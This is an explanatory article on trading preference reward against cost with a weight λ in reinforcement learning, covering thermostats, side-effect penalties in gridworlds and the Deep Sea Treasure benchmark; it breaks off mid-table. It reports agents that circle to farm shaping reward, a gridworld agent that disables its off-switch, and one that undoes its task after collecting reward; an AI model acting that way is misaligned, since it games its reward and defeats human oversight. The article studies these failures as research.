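# Weighing Preference Satisfaction Against Cost in a Reinforcement-Learning Reward

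## How one number combines preference and cost

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it for robots, heating systems and language models. The score has to be a single number, but designers usually care about more than one thing, such as a warm house and a small electricity bill, or a correct answer that does not take an hour of computing. Designers commonly score how well the behaviour satisfies someone's preferences, then subtract a penalty for what it uses up or damages, after multiplying that penalty by a weight. The weight determines how much of one thing the trained system will give up for the other, and the result is often not what the designer intended.

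A thermostat that learns is an example of an *agent*. Every fifteen minutes it reads the room temperature, the weather forecast and the time of day, which together make up the *state*, and sets the heat pump's power level, which is the *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, such as "below 20 degrees before breakfast, run at half power", and training changes that rule. After each action, the thermostat receives a *reward*, a number that goes up when the occupants are comfortable and down when the pump draws power. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as a week of heating.

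Later rewards usually count for less. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) gives the standard definition of a policy's value as the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Discounting matters for a thermostat because heating uses energy before it produces comfort. With fifteen-minute steps, comfort two hours from now counts for 78% of comfort now if γ = 0.97, and 99% if γ = 0.999. A low γ therefore biases the thermostat against heating in advance, separately from any weight placed on energy.

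### The weighted sum

Write P for the preference reward and C for the cost. The training signal is then

P − λC

where λ (lambda) is the trade-off weight. The technical name is linear scalarisation. Its great attraction is that it needs no new machinery. As long as P and C share the same discount factor, the return of the combined reward equals the return of P minus λ times the return of C, so any ordinary learning algorithm will run on it. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation, that a weighted sum turns a problem with several objectives into an equivalent problem with one, and add that it may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

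Many papers instead write the reward as wP − (1−w)C, with w between 0 and 1. Dividing by w gives P − ((1−w)/w)C, so this form is equivalent to setting λ = (1−w)/w. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the optimal policy stays the same. However, equal steps in w change λ by different amounts. Moving w from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers λ from 1 to 0.67, while moving w from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers λ from 9 to 4.

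Conventions also differ on which term the weight multiplies. The default reward in the building simulator described in *SINERGYM* (2024) puts weight ω on power and 1 − ω on comfort, so a higher ω means a higher λ. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) puts the weight on discomfort, so λ in its experiments is one divided by the reported weight.

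### λ has units

λ is an exchange rate: the amount of preference reward that one unit of cost is worth. If C counts euros and λ = 2, then spending another euro pays off only when it buys more than 2 units of preference reward. Suppose the designer now records the bill in cents. Every cost figure grows a hundredfold, so λ must shrink to 0.02 to leave the behaviour as it was. A designer who forgets this has made electricity a hundred times dearer.

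For the same reason, λ = 1 means that one unit of whatever P counts trades for one unit of whatever C counts, not that the two are balanced. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, uses the simulator's default of ω = 0.5 and describes it as "seeking a complete balance between comfort and power requirements". But the power term is in watts and the comfort term is in degrees, so a building that draws 2,000 watts while 2 degrees too cold produces raw penalties of 2,000 and 2. Whether ω = 0.5 balances them depends on a separate scaling constant for each term, and these constants largely determine the trade-off. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) describes their purpose as "to account for varying units".

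Small weights can mislead in the same way. The building reward in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies emissions by 0.001, which the thesis presents as the relative emphasis on emissions over comfort. The weight reflects the units of energy and carbon intensity at least as much. The number of zones can also affect the balance. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) adds up discomfort over eight zones and weighs the total against a single power term. In a house with four zones, the same weight would give comfort roughly half as much influence.

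People can judge the exchange rate more easily when it is converted into familiar quantities. Liebeskind and colleagues trained heating controllers for a simulated house of 192 square metres in Brussels, measuring discomfort in kelvin-hours (one degree outside the comfort band for one hour). They divided energy use by a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day. These figures imply that at their highest comfort weight, 2, avoiding one kelvin-hour justifies using about 8 kWh of electricity for the whole house. At their lowest, 0.02, it justifies 0.08 kWh. That is hard to guess from the weight alone, but an occupant could easily say whether it is worth using 0.08 kWh to avoid an hour at one degree too cold.

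Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, tried to build this reading into the reward. Their benchmark contains 6,000 simulated buildings, and they wanted a single weight to mean the same thing in all of them. They divided energy use by the average consumption of a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate, and left temperature in degrees, on the grounds that one degree means the same everywhere. The weight then states how much temperature deviation is worth one unit of baseline energy. (They square the deviation, so a weight of 5 equates baseline consumption with being about 2.2 degrees off, not 5.)

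The normalisation helped only partly. Taboga and colleagues trained policies at weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two building types. In the medium-sized office, the typical temperature deviation barely changed as the weight rose. In the small office, the high weights produced a policy that switched the heating and cooling off. The researchers chose 0.5 because it gave no such degenerate policy in any building in their small test set. Fixing the units makes λ easier to interpret, but how much comfort a unit of energy provides still depends on the building. Choosing weights by trial is common in this field. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen that way.

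### Three heating policies

A small example shows where the behaviour changes. Suppose the thermostat has only three policies open to it, with these returns:

- full heating: P = 10, C = 6
- moderate heating: P = 6, C = 3
- off: P = 0, C = 0

The weighted sums are 10 − 6λ, 6 − 3λ and 0.

| λ | Full heating | Moderate heating | Off | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | full |
| 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 0 | full and moderate tie |
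| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | moderate |
| 1.9 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | moderate |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | moderate and off tie |
| 2.5 | −5 | −1.5 | 0 | off |

Going from moderate to full heating adds 4 units of preference reward and 3 units of cost, so it raises the combined reward when λ is below 4/3. Going from off to moderate adds 6 units of preference reward and 3 of cost, so it raises the combined reward when λ is below 2. Moderate heating is therefore the best policy for any λ between 4/3 and 2.

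This makes tuning awkward. A designer who raises λ from 1.4 to 1.9 sees no change and may conclude that the weight hardly matters, but a further small increase to 2.1 leaves the house cold. On the w scale, moderate heating is best only between 0.33 and 0.43, and the "even" setting of w = 0.5 gives full heating. The same mechanism applies to a real thermostat, but it has far more than three policies, so its steps are smaller and its behaviour usually looks smoother.

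### Raising λ never raises the cost of the optimum

In the example the cost of the best policy goes 6, 3, 0 as λ rises. That direction holds in general. Let A be an optimal policy at weight λ₁, and B an optimal policy at a larger weight λ₂. Each beats or ties with the other at its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives the third line:

P(A) − λ₁C(A) ≥ P(B) − λ₁C(B)

P(B) − λ₂C(B) ≥ P(A) − λ₂C(A)

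(λ₂ − λ₁)(C(A) − C(B)) ≥ 0

The preference terms cancel in the addition. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C(A) must be at least C(B). If λ₁ is not negative, substituting this into the top line shows that P(A) is also at least P(B), so a higher weight never increases preference satisfaction at the optimum.

This is an old argument from optimisation theory. Freund (2004) proves it as part of the penalty lemma in *Penalty and Barrier Methods for Constrained Optimization*, and the lecture notes by Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013), *Penalty Methods*, include the addition step. Both concern penalties for breaking a constraint, but the algebra is the same whatever the penalty measures. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, had already stressed that weights of this kind work for arbitrary functions over any set, including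 a set of thermostat policies, so the functions need not be smooth and the choices need not be continuous.

In this result, "cost" means C exactly as the reward computes it, discounted and averaged over episodes, so a higher λ may still increase some other cost that the designer left out. "Optimal" means the exact optimum, which training may not reach. Learning algorithms start from random settings and use a limited number of episodes, so two runs with the same λ can end with different policies.

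Liebeskind and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the Brussels house at twelve values of the weight λ, with five runs each. They also tested a controller that plans ahead with a model of the house. As λ falls from 50 to 0.5, energy use rises and discomfort falls, monotonically "up to the run-to-run variation". At the highest λ, the best policy is not to heat, which resulted in 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over a fourteen-day episode, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort band. At λ = 0.5, the SAC controllers averaged 13 kelvin-hours of discomfort.

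Most of the change in energy use happens between λ of about 20 and 2.5. Below that the curve is nearly flat. From λ = 2.7 to 0.5, four steps on the grid, the learners' energy use rises by 5% and 9%, or 1 to 2% a step. The spread between runs at λ = 0.5 is about 1.4%, so someone who trained one controller at each of two neighbouring weights could easily see energy use fall at the lower weight, where it should rise. That wouldn't contradict the proof, and the comparison would be weak evidence about the weight's effect.

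The same λ also produced different behaviour depending on the algorithm. The planning controller started to heat only once λ had fallen to between 14 and 9, while the learners were already heating at higher values. The planner optimised over just 24 hours and gave no value to warmth left in the building after that, so it counted less of the benefit of heating. With its own setting of λ, each algorithm could reach nearly the same combinations of energy and discomfort as the others. A weight copied from one paper into a different training set-up may therefore produce a different balance between energy use and discomfort.

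### The Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the other. In the heating example, a fourth policy could be moderate heating with a window open, with P = 6 and C = 5. Ordinary moderate heating dominates it because it gives the same comfort at a lower cost. Full heating, moderate heating and off do not dominate one another, since the more comfortable policy in any pair also has the higher cost. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Felten and colleagues call this set the "Pareto set" and reserve "Pareto front" for the policies' pairs of scores.

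With any λ above zero, the optimal policy lies on the front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Raising λ moves the optimum along the front towards lower cost or leaves it where it is. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes the ratio of the two weights as selecting an operating point on the trade-off between energy and comfort.

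How far a change in λ moves the optimum depends on the shape of the front. In the Brussels house, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took less than 0.6 kWh in the range where λ had most effect, and up to 6.5 kWh towards the comfortable end. The optimal policy adds heating until avoiding the next kelvin-hour would take more energy than is worthwhile at that λ. On the steep part of the front, even a large cut in λ therefore adds only a little heating.

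Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate Everett's main theorem that an option that is optimal at some weight is also the best of all options that cost no more than it does. Moderate heating is optimal at λ = 1.5, so no policy with a cost of 3 or less can have a preference reward above 6. The reverse does not always hold, because the front can contain policies that are not optimal at any weight. Brooks and Geoffrion note that in many practical problems, no weight gives a solution that exactly meets a given cost limit.

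### Two meanings of reward shaping

Engineers often call any extra term in a reward "shaping", but only potential-based terms are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

One is a hint that speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints safely. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

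F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. For the thermostat, Φ might be higher the closer the room is to its target temperature, so that a move towards the target earns a bonus and a move away loses one. Over an episode the terms cancel in a chain. The γΦ of each state on arrival meets the −Φ of the same state on departure, and what remains is −Φ of the starting state, plus an end term that is zero under the usual conditions. No policy chooses its starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays put. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through the full proof and points out that it protects near-optimal policies too, which is useful given that training rarely finds the exact optimum.

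Klassen also shows what can go wrong without a potential. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To guide it, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had seen this problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle, which rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A potential prevents this because a step back then takes away the 3 points that the step forward added.

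A bad potential does limited harm. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, and a learner can correct those estimates with experience. According to slides from a 2024 course at Brown University, a terrible potential can slow training and waste exploration, but the optimal policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

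A cost penalty is one of those other terms. Suppose the thermostat heats a room in the evening and lets it cool overnight, so that the next evening begins in the same state. Without discounting, the potential terms around that loop add up to zero, but the electricity penalties do not, so a policy that uses more energy loses more reward. Subtracting λC therefore changes which policy is optimal, as intended. In the three-policy example, it replaces full heating with moderate heating at λ = 1.5. More training helps with a poor Φ but cannot help with a poor λ. For example, above λ = 2, even a thermostat that learns perfectly will leave the heating off.

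## Gridworld agents under small and large penalties

The thermostat had only three policies, so it was easy to find the weights at which the best one changed. Most problems have too many policies to list, but a designer can still ask how small λ must be to leave the best policy unchanged, and what the agent will do when λ is very large. Researchers often study this in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The boards are simple enough that the desired behaviour is clear and departures from it are easy to see.

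Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, address both questions for a reward of the form

r − λD(p‖q)

where r is the task reward, p gives the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes, and q gives the probabilities the designer would prefer. (They write β for the weight.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) log(p(o)/q(o))

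The sum runs over the outcomes o. It is zero when p and q match, and it grows as the action makes unwanted outcomes more likely.

The gridworld agent earns reward for its task and loses reward for unmet preferences. This reverses the thermostat's setup, which rewarded meeting the occupants' preferences and penalized energy use. P is therefore the task reward, C is the divergence, and a higher λ gives the preferences more influence. The "preferences" are numbers the designer writes down, not measurements of what people want.

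If the designer gives an outcome a preferred probability of zero, any action that might produce it has infinite cost. For example, the cost is infinite when p = (0.3, 0.7) and q = (1, 0). Changing q to (0.999, 0.001) lowers the cost to 4.22, and changing it to (0.9999, 0.0001) lowers it to 5.84. For this action, choosing 0.0001 instead of 0.001 matters as much as raising λ by 38%.

### What a small weight leaves alone

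Wu and colleagues give an example with a single decision, two actions and two outcomes. The designer prefers the outcomes to occur with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. One action produces exactly those probabilities but earns no task reward. The other earns a reward of 1 but always leads to the second outcome, so its cost is log 4, or about 1.39. With the cost weighted by λ, the actions score 0 and 1 − λ log 4, which are equal at λ = 1/log 4, or about 0.72. At λ = 0.5, the rewarding action scores higher by 0.31. At λ = 0.75, it scores −0.04, so the agent chooses the other action and earns no task reward.

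For larger problems, they prove a bound on how much task value a penalty can destroy. Let A be the best policy for the task alone and B the best policy at weight λ. Since B has the higher weighted sum, P(B) − λC(B) ≥ P(A) − λC(A). Rearranging gives

P(A) − P(B) ≤ λ(C(A) − C(B)) ≤ λC_max/(1 − γ)

where C_max is the largest cost a single step can have, and C_max/(1 − γ) is the discounted total of paying it at every step forever. In other words, the agent gives up task value only in exchange for lower cost, and never at a worse rate than λ. The right-hand bound can be too loose to be useful. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and preferred probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, it allows a loss of up to 6.9, which means nothing if the whole task is worth 1.

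A small enough weight also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, provided that every state has a single best action. Let Δ be the smallest margin, over all states, by which the best action's return exceeds the second-best action's. The penalty lowers an action's return by at most λC_max/(1 − γ) and never raises it. If that amount is less than Δ, the best action in each state remains the best. In the one-step example, Δ = 1, C_max = log 4 and γ = 0, so the condition is λ < 0.72, and the optimal action changes exactly at that bound. In most problems, the policy also stays optimal at some weights above the bound.

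The guarantee fails when there are ties. Suppose two actions both earn a task reward of 1, but one has a cost of 0.29 and the other 1.39. Both are optimal without a penalty, but with any positive λ, only the lower-cost action is. Ties are common in gridworlds, where going right and then down is often as quick as going down and then right. The agent loses no task value when a small penalty breaks a tie, and this can be what the designer wants, for instance if one of two equally short routes would break a vase.

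### What a large weight puts first

Now let λ grow. If the task reward on a single step never exceeds R_max in size, Wu and colleagues show that the optimal policy's cost is within

2R_max/(λ(1 − γ))

of the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Doubling λ halves this gap. In the limit, the agent minimises cost first and uses the task reward only to choose among policies that tie for the lowest cost. It would then give up any amount of task reward for the slightest reduction in cost.

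This result needs the task reward to have an upper limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to follow norms, argues against penalties for violations because, if the reward is unbounded, some reward may be high enough to make a violation worthwhile. Its agent instead estimates future violations and future reward separately. It narrows its options to the actions that do best on violations, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. This gives the same ordering as the large-weight limit without using λ.

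The agent minimises its total discounted cost over time, which can mean taking an action that costs more at the next step. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, one action costs nothing now but leads to a state that costs 1 at every later step, while the other costs 1 now and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 9 and 1, so an agent that always chose the lowest cost at the next step would choose wrongly. Below γ = 0.5 the first action has the lower total, whatever the value of λ.

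### A small weight in DoorKey

Wu and colleagues also report an experiment in DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. After two million training steps, agents trained with λ = 0.01 succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 90.5% for agents with no penalty. The average episode lasted 29 steps with the penalty and 75 without.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, reported without the spread. If two of the unpenalised runs had reached 98% and the third 75.5%, their average would also be 90.5%, so one poor run could explain the whole difference.

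The penalty's contribution is also unclear. The public code calculates outcome probabilities from the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, not from predictions. The resulting penalty is 2.76 at the goal and approaches 6.91 far away, so it both indicates where the goal is and penalizes every step. If the runs used this code, then at λ = 0.01 the total penalty before discounting was at least 2.1 for a 75-step episode and at least 0.8 for a 29-step episode, in a task with a maximum reward of 1. A constant penalty per step might have encouraged short episodes just as well. A distance-based penalty can also hinder the agent when the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal.

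Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control for plain distance guidance. Their records also don't show which version of the code produced the results, how many test episodes they ran, or whether the average lengths include failed episodes. They plan to compare six rewards, including a flat step cost, a direct distance penalty and a potential-based term, using ten new training runs for each, but have no results yet.

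They also searched for a good weight automatically. Each round tried several weights, trained a new agent on each, and centred the next round on the weights whose agents succeeded most often. The average weight fell from 0.106 to 0.045, then 0.019 and 0.017 over four rounds. This suggests that smaller penalties interfered less with learning the task, though the public script also moves towards smaller weights whenever every agent in a round fails. With the script's default settings, the search would take 306 million training steps, 153 times as many as a single run.

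### When doing nothing is free

In DoorKey, the agent incurs a penalty at every step until the episode ends, even if it stands still. Side-effect penalties, by contrast, usually don't apply to inaction, so giving them a large weight can stop the agent from acting at all.

A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task reward ignores, such as a vase broken on the way across a room. Designers can't list every possible side effect, so several researchers have tried to penalise disruption in general. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalised each action by how much it changed the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore has zero penalty by definition. They generated the other goals at random, 30 by default. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, affects many of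 these goals and so incurs a large penalty.

They divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the random goals. Reaching the goal square ends the episode and reduces that ability to zero, so it always incurs a penalty of 1. The task reward is also 1, so with the penalty weighted by λ, finishing the task gives a net reward of 1 − λ. When they varied λ, small values led the agent to push the crate into the corner, and above λ = 1 the agent never went to the goal. Their default was 0.67. They suggested lowering λ from a high value until the agent becomes effective, which is safer than starting low and waiting for damage.

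That advice works only if some range of weights gives useful behaviour without damage. In one of their five gridworlds, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, and the desired behaviour is to leave the switch alone. Their basic learner did so only when λ was above 1, and at those values it no longer finished its task in the other worlds. This happened because the penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. In a simplified calculation they give, that penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone at λ = 0.67.

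Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found more cases in which the cost measure mattered more than the weight. For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. One penalty, based on whether the agent could still return to a baseline state such as the starting position, failed in the crate world even at its best weight. Pushing the crate in either direction made an exact return impossible, so the harmful and harmless pushes both received the maximum penalty. Penalties based on how many states became harder to reach, or on how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals changed, solved this problem.

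In another of their gridworlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under most of the penalties that compared the world with what would have happened without the agent, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Once the agent has the reward, only the penalty remains, so any positive λ gives it the same reason to put the vase back. The problem went away when the penalty instead compared each action with doing nothing for that one step.

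Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and reflected what the designer really wanted. That is reasonable in a gridworld built for testing, but elsewhere a designer who had such a score could use it as the reward.

### Two sweeps in a larger world

Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) tested a simple penalty in a more complicated grid, where coloured cells live, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Nearby green patterns are fragile and don't affect the task reward. The penalty is λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives their results for the removal task, first on boards where nothing changes unless the agent acts, then on boards with "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random. All figures are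 fractions of the maximum possible.

| λ | Still boards: task | Still boards: green damage | Spawners: task | Spawners: green damage | Spawners: yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

On the still boards, the penalty worked roughly as intended. At λ = 1, it prevented almost a third of the damage with a small loss in performance. Higher weights prevented more damage, but with a much larger loss in performance.

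With spawners, the agent wiped out the yellow patterns at λ = 0.5 because every new yellow cell counted as a change from the starting state. Randomness alone produces a score of about 0.1. By λ = 1.5, the agent did almost nothing. C did not measure disruption to the yellow patterns, so a higher λ could increase that disruption.

In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. A weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while green damage rose from 0.62 to 0.65. None of the weights tested on that task made the agent safer.

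In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the count of changed cells with the earlier penalty on changes in the ability to pursue other goals, using a single randomly generated goal. On a building task with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. Agents trained with Wainwright and Eckersley's type of penalty usually earned nothing on that task. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On one removal task, their penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and the cell count did much better.

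They also compared final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on an easier building task. At 0.1 the agent kept 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

In these experiments, λ started at 0.001 or 0.01 and rose gradually during training. If an agent hasn't yet learned to earn reward safely, doing nothing may be the best policy it has found, even when a better one exists. An agent may therefore be inactive because λ is too high for the task, or because λ rose before the agent had learned the task. Lowering the final value of λ fixes the first problem, while a slower increase may be enough to fix the second.

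### Where no weight works

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes environments in which no penalty weight λ is useful. In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movement eventually makes the world very different from what it would have been. A penalty on all differences then discourages every action, and a λ low enough to let the agent move is too low to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent with an accurate model of physics foresees more consequences from every step. A useful penalty therefore has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which general penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

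They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe. A self-driving car that stops steering on a motorway will crash, so inaction is a poor standard for judging its other actions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same form of reward, outcome minus a weight times the harm rate, but measures harm against a reference action, such as staying in the lane, that the designer can specify or take from an existing policy.

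Recent work has applied side-effect penalties to agents built on language models. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks by typing computer commands, with a reward for success and a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting files. The agent committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on success alone. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to 13 per episode, so the penalty did not make it passive. But it completed only about 10% of tasks, against 12% without the penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the penalty affects a capable agent.

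In a separate test, Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, and task success fell to zero in every run. They recommend penalising specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. Many useful policies never incur such a narrow penalty, so even a very large λ need not stop the agent from working.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent third team. Penalising that harm cut its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also lowered the share of favours that agents granted, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

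## A treasure hunt with trade-offs that no weight selects

In the gridworlds, a weight often failed because the cost term measured the wrong thing. A weighted sum can also fail when both terms are correct, because some good trade-offs are not optimal at any λ. Deep Sea Treasure, a small game for testing multi-objective learning algorithms, illustrates this with whole numbers.

A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. There are ten treasures on the seabed, with the more valuable ones further away, and reaching any of them ends the episode. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) gives the original rules: each step subtracts one point for time, and the only other reward is the treasure's value. The submarine can reach only 60 squares and nothing happens by chance, so one can work out the best route to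 each treasure by hand. Here P is the treasure's value and C is the number of steps.

The treasure values differ between versions of the game. The table uses the original values, as do Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It gives the shortest route to each treasure and the undiscounted weighted sum, treasure − λ × steps, at three weights.

| Treasure | Steps | λ = 6 | λ = 6.83 | λ = 7 |
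|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −5.8 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | −16 | −18.5 | −19 |
| 3 | 5 | −27 | −31.2 | −32 |
| 5 | 7 | −37 | −42.8 | −44 |
| 8 | 8 | −40 | −46.7 | −48 |
| 16 | 9 | −38 | −45.5 | −47 |
| 24 | 13 | −54 | −64.8 | −67 |
| 50 | 14 | −34 | −45.7 | −48 |
| 74 | 17 | −28 | −42.2 | −45 |
| 124 | 19 | 10 | −5.8 | −9 |

The richest treasure has the highest score at λ = 6 and the nearest one at λ = 7. They tie when 124 − 19λ = 1 − λ, which gives λ = 123/18, or about 6.83 points per step. None of the other eight treasures has the highest score at any λ. The treasure worth 74, for example, outscores the nearest one only if λ is below about 4.6, and the richest only if λ is above 25. Yet all ten are on the Pareto front, since every richer treasure takes longer to reach. A designer who prefers 50 points in 14 steps can't select it with any weight.

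### The convex hull

Each route can be plotted as a point, with steps on the horizontal axis and treasure on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope λ, and higher lines have higher sums. The best route is therefore the first point that a ruler tilted at slope λ touches as it is lowered from above.

The ruler can touch only the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around all the points. In the treasure hunt, the hull's upper edge is a straight line from the nearest treasure to the richest. At 14 steps the line is at a height of about 90, but the treasure there is worth only 50. Researchers call a front that sags inwards like this *concave*.

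Moderate heating avoided this problem in the thermostat example because it gave 6 units of comfort at a cost of 3, while the straight line from "off" to full heating gives only 5 at that cost. If moderate heating had given 4 units of comfort, it would still have been on the Pareto front, but the best policy would have switched directly from full heating to off at λ = 1.67.

On a concave front, a tiny change in λ can therefore change the behaviour completely. Raising λ from 6.8 to 6.9 cuts the journey from 19 steps to 1 and the treasure from 124 to 1. Changes that keep λ below 6.8 or above 6.9 don't affect the behaviour.

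Van Moffaert and colleagues found this jump in training when they tried eleven pairs of weights in steps of 0.1. The learner always went to the richest treasure when the weight on time was 0.6 or less, and always to the nearest when it was 0.7 or more. In terms of λ, the jump came between 1.5 and 2.33. This is well below 6.83 because they used a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the value of 124 points on the nineteenth step to 18.6 at the start and moves the switch to λ = 2.30.

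With other treasure values, the weighted sum works much better. In MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, the default map for *Deep-Sea-Treasure* has a front that bulges outwards and a top treasure of 23.7. The library's *Available environments* lists the original values separately, under the label "concave". Using values from the same source as the default map, *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that weighted sums found eight of the ten trade-offs, and predicts that better-chosen weights would find all ten. A good result on "Deep Sea Treasure" is therefore little evidence that a method handles concave fronts unless the paper says which map it used.

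### Measuring the distance from an ideal

*Chebyshev scalarisation* replaces the weighted sum with a weighted distance from an ideal result. In the treasure hunt, the ideal is a treasure of 124 in a single step, which no route achieves. Each route falls short of it on treasure, on time or on both. The score is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, and the best route is the one with the lowest score:

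max(124 − treasure, λ × (steps − 1))

At λ = 6, the nearest treasure scores 123 and the richest 108. The treasure worth 50 misses the ideal by 74 points and by 13 steps, so it scores max(74, 78) = 78, the lowest of the ten. As λ rises, every treasure gets its turn. The one worth 74 wins between about 2.8 and 4.6, the one worth 50 from there to 7.7, and the nearest only above 61.5. (λ multiplies a shortfall here, so these values aren't comparable with those for the weighted sum.)

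The Chebyshev method replaces the ruler with a right-angled corner, which can reach into a dent. The ideal is unknown in advance, so Van Moffaert and colleagues used the best value found so far for each objective, plus a small constant. With ten weight settings, their Chebyshev learner ended with eight of the ten trade-offs, and the weighted-sum learner ended with two.

### Why a non-linear score is harder to learn

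The calculation above compares complete routes. A reinforcement learner usually chooses one move at a time, and standard methods make this manageable by using rewards that add up. Q-learning, for example, estimates the reward still to come for each state and action. With a weighted sum, the steps already taken lower the score of every remaining option by the same amount, so the learner can ignore those steps.

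With a Chebyshev score, the best move depends on the past as well as on the submarine's position. Suppose the submarine wanders for ten steps at λ = 6 and ends up back at the start. Reaching the treasure worth 50 would now take 24 steps in total and score 138. The treasure worth 16 becomes the best choice because its score is lower, at 108. Felten and colleagues therefore gave the neural network the reward collected so far as an extra input, which let them learn policies in the concave part of the original map.

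That repair isn't always enough when chance is involved. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) uses a constructed two-step problem called Space Traders to show why. A ship must carry goods from planet A to planet B and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow safe route, a faster one where pirates may attack, or a teleporter that sometimes fails.

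| Route | Outward: success | Outward: mean time | Return: success | Return: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
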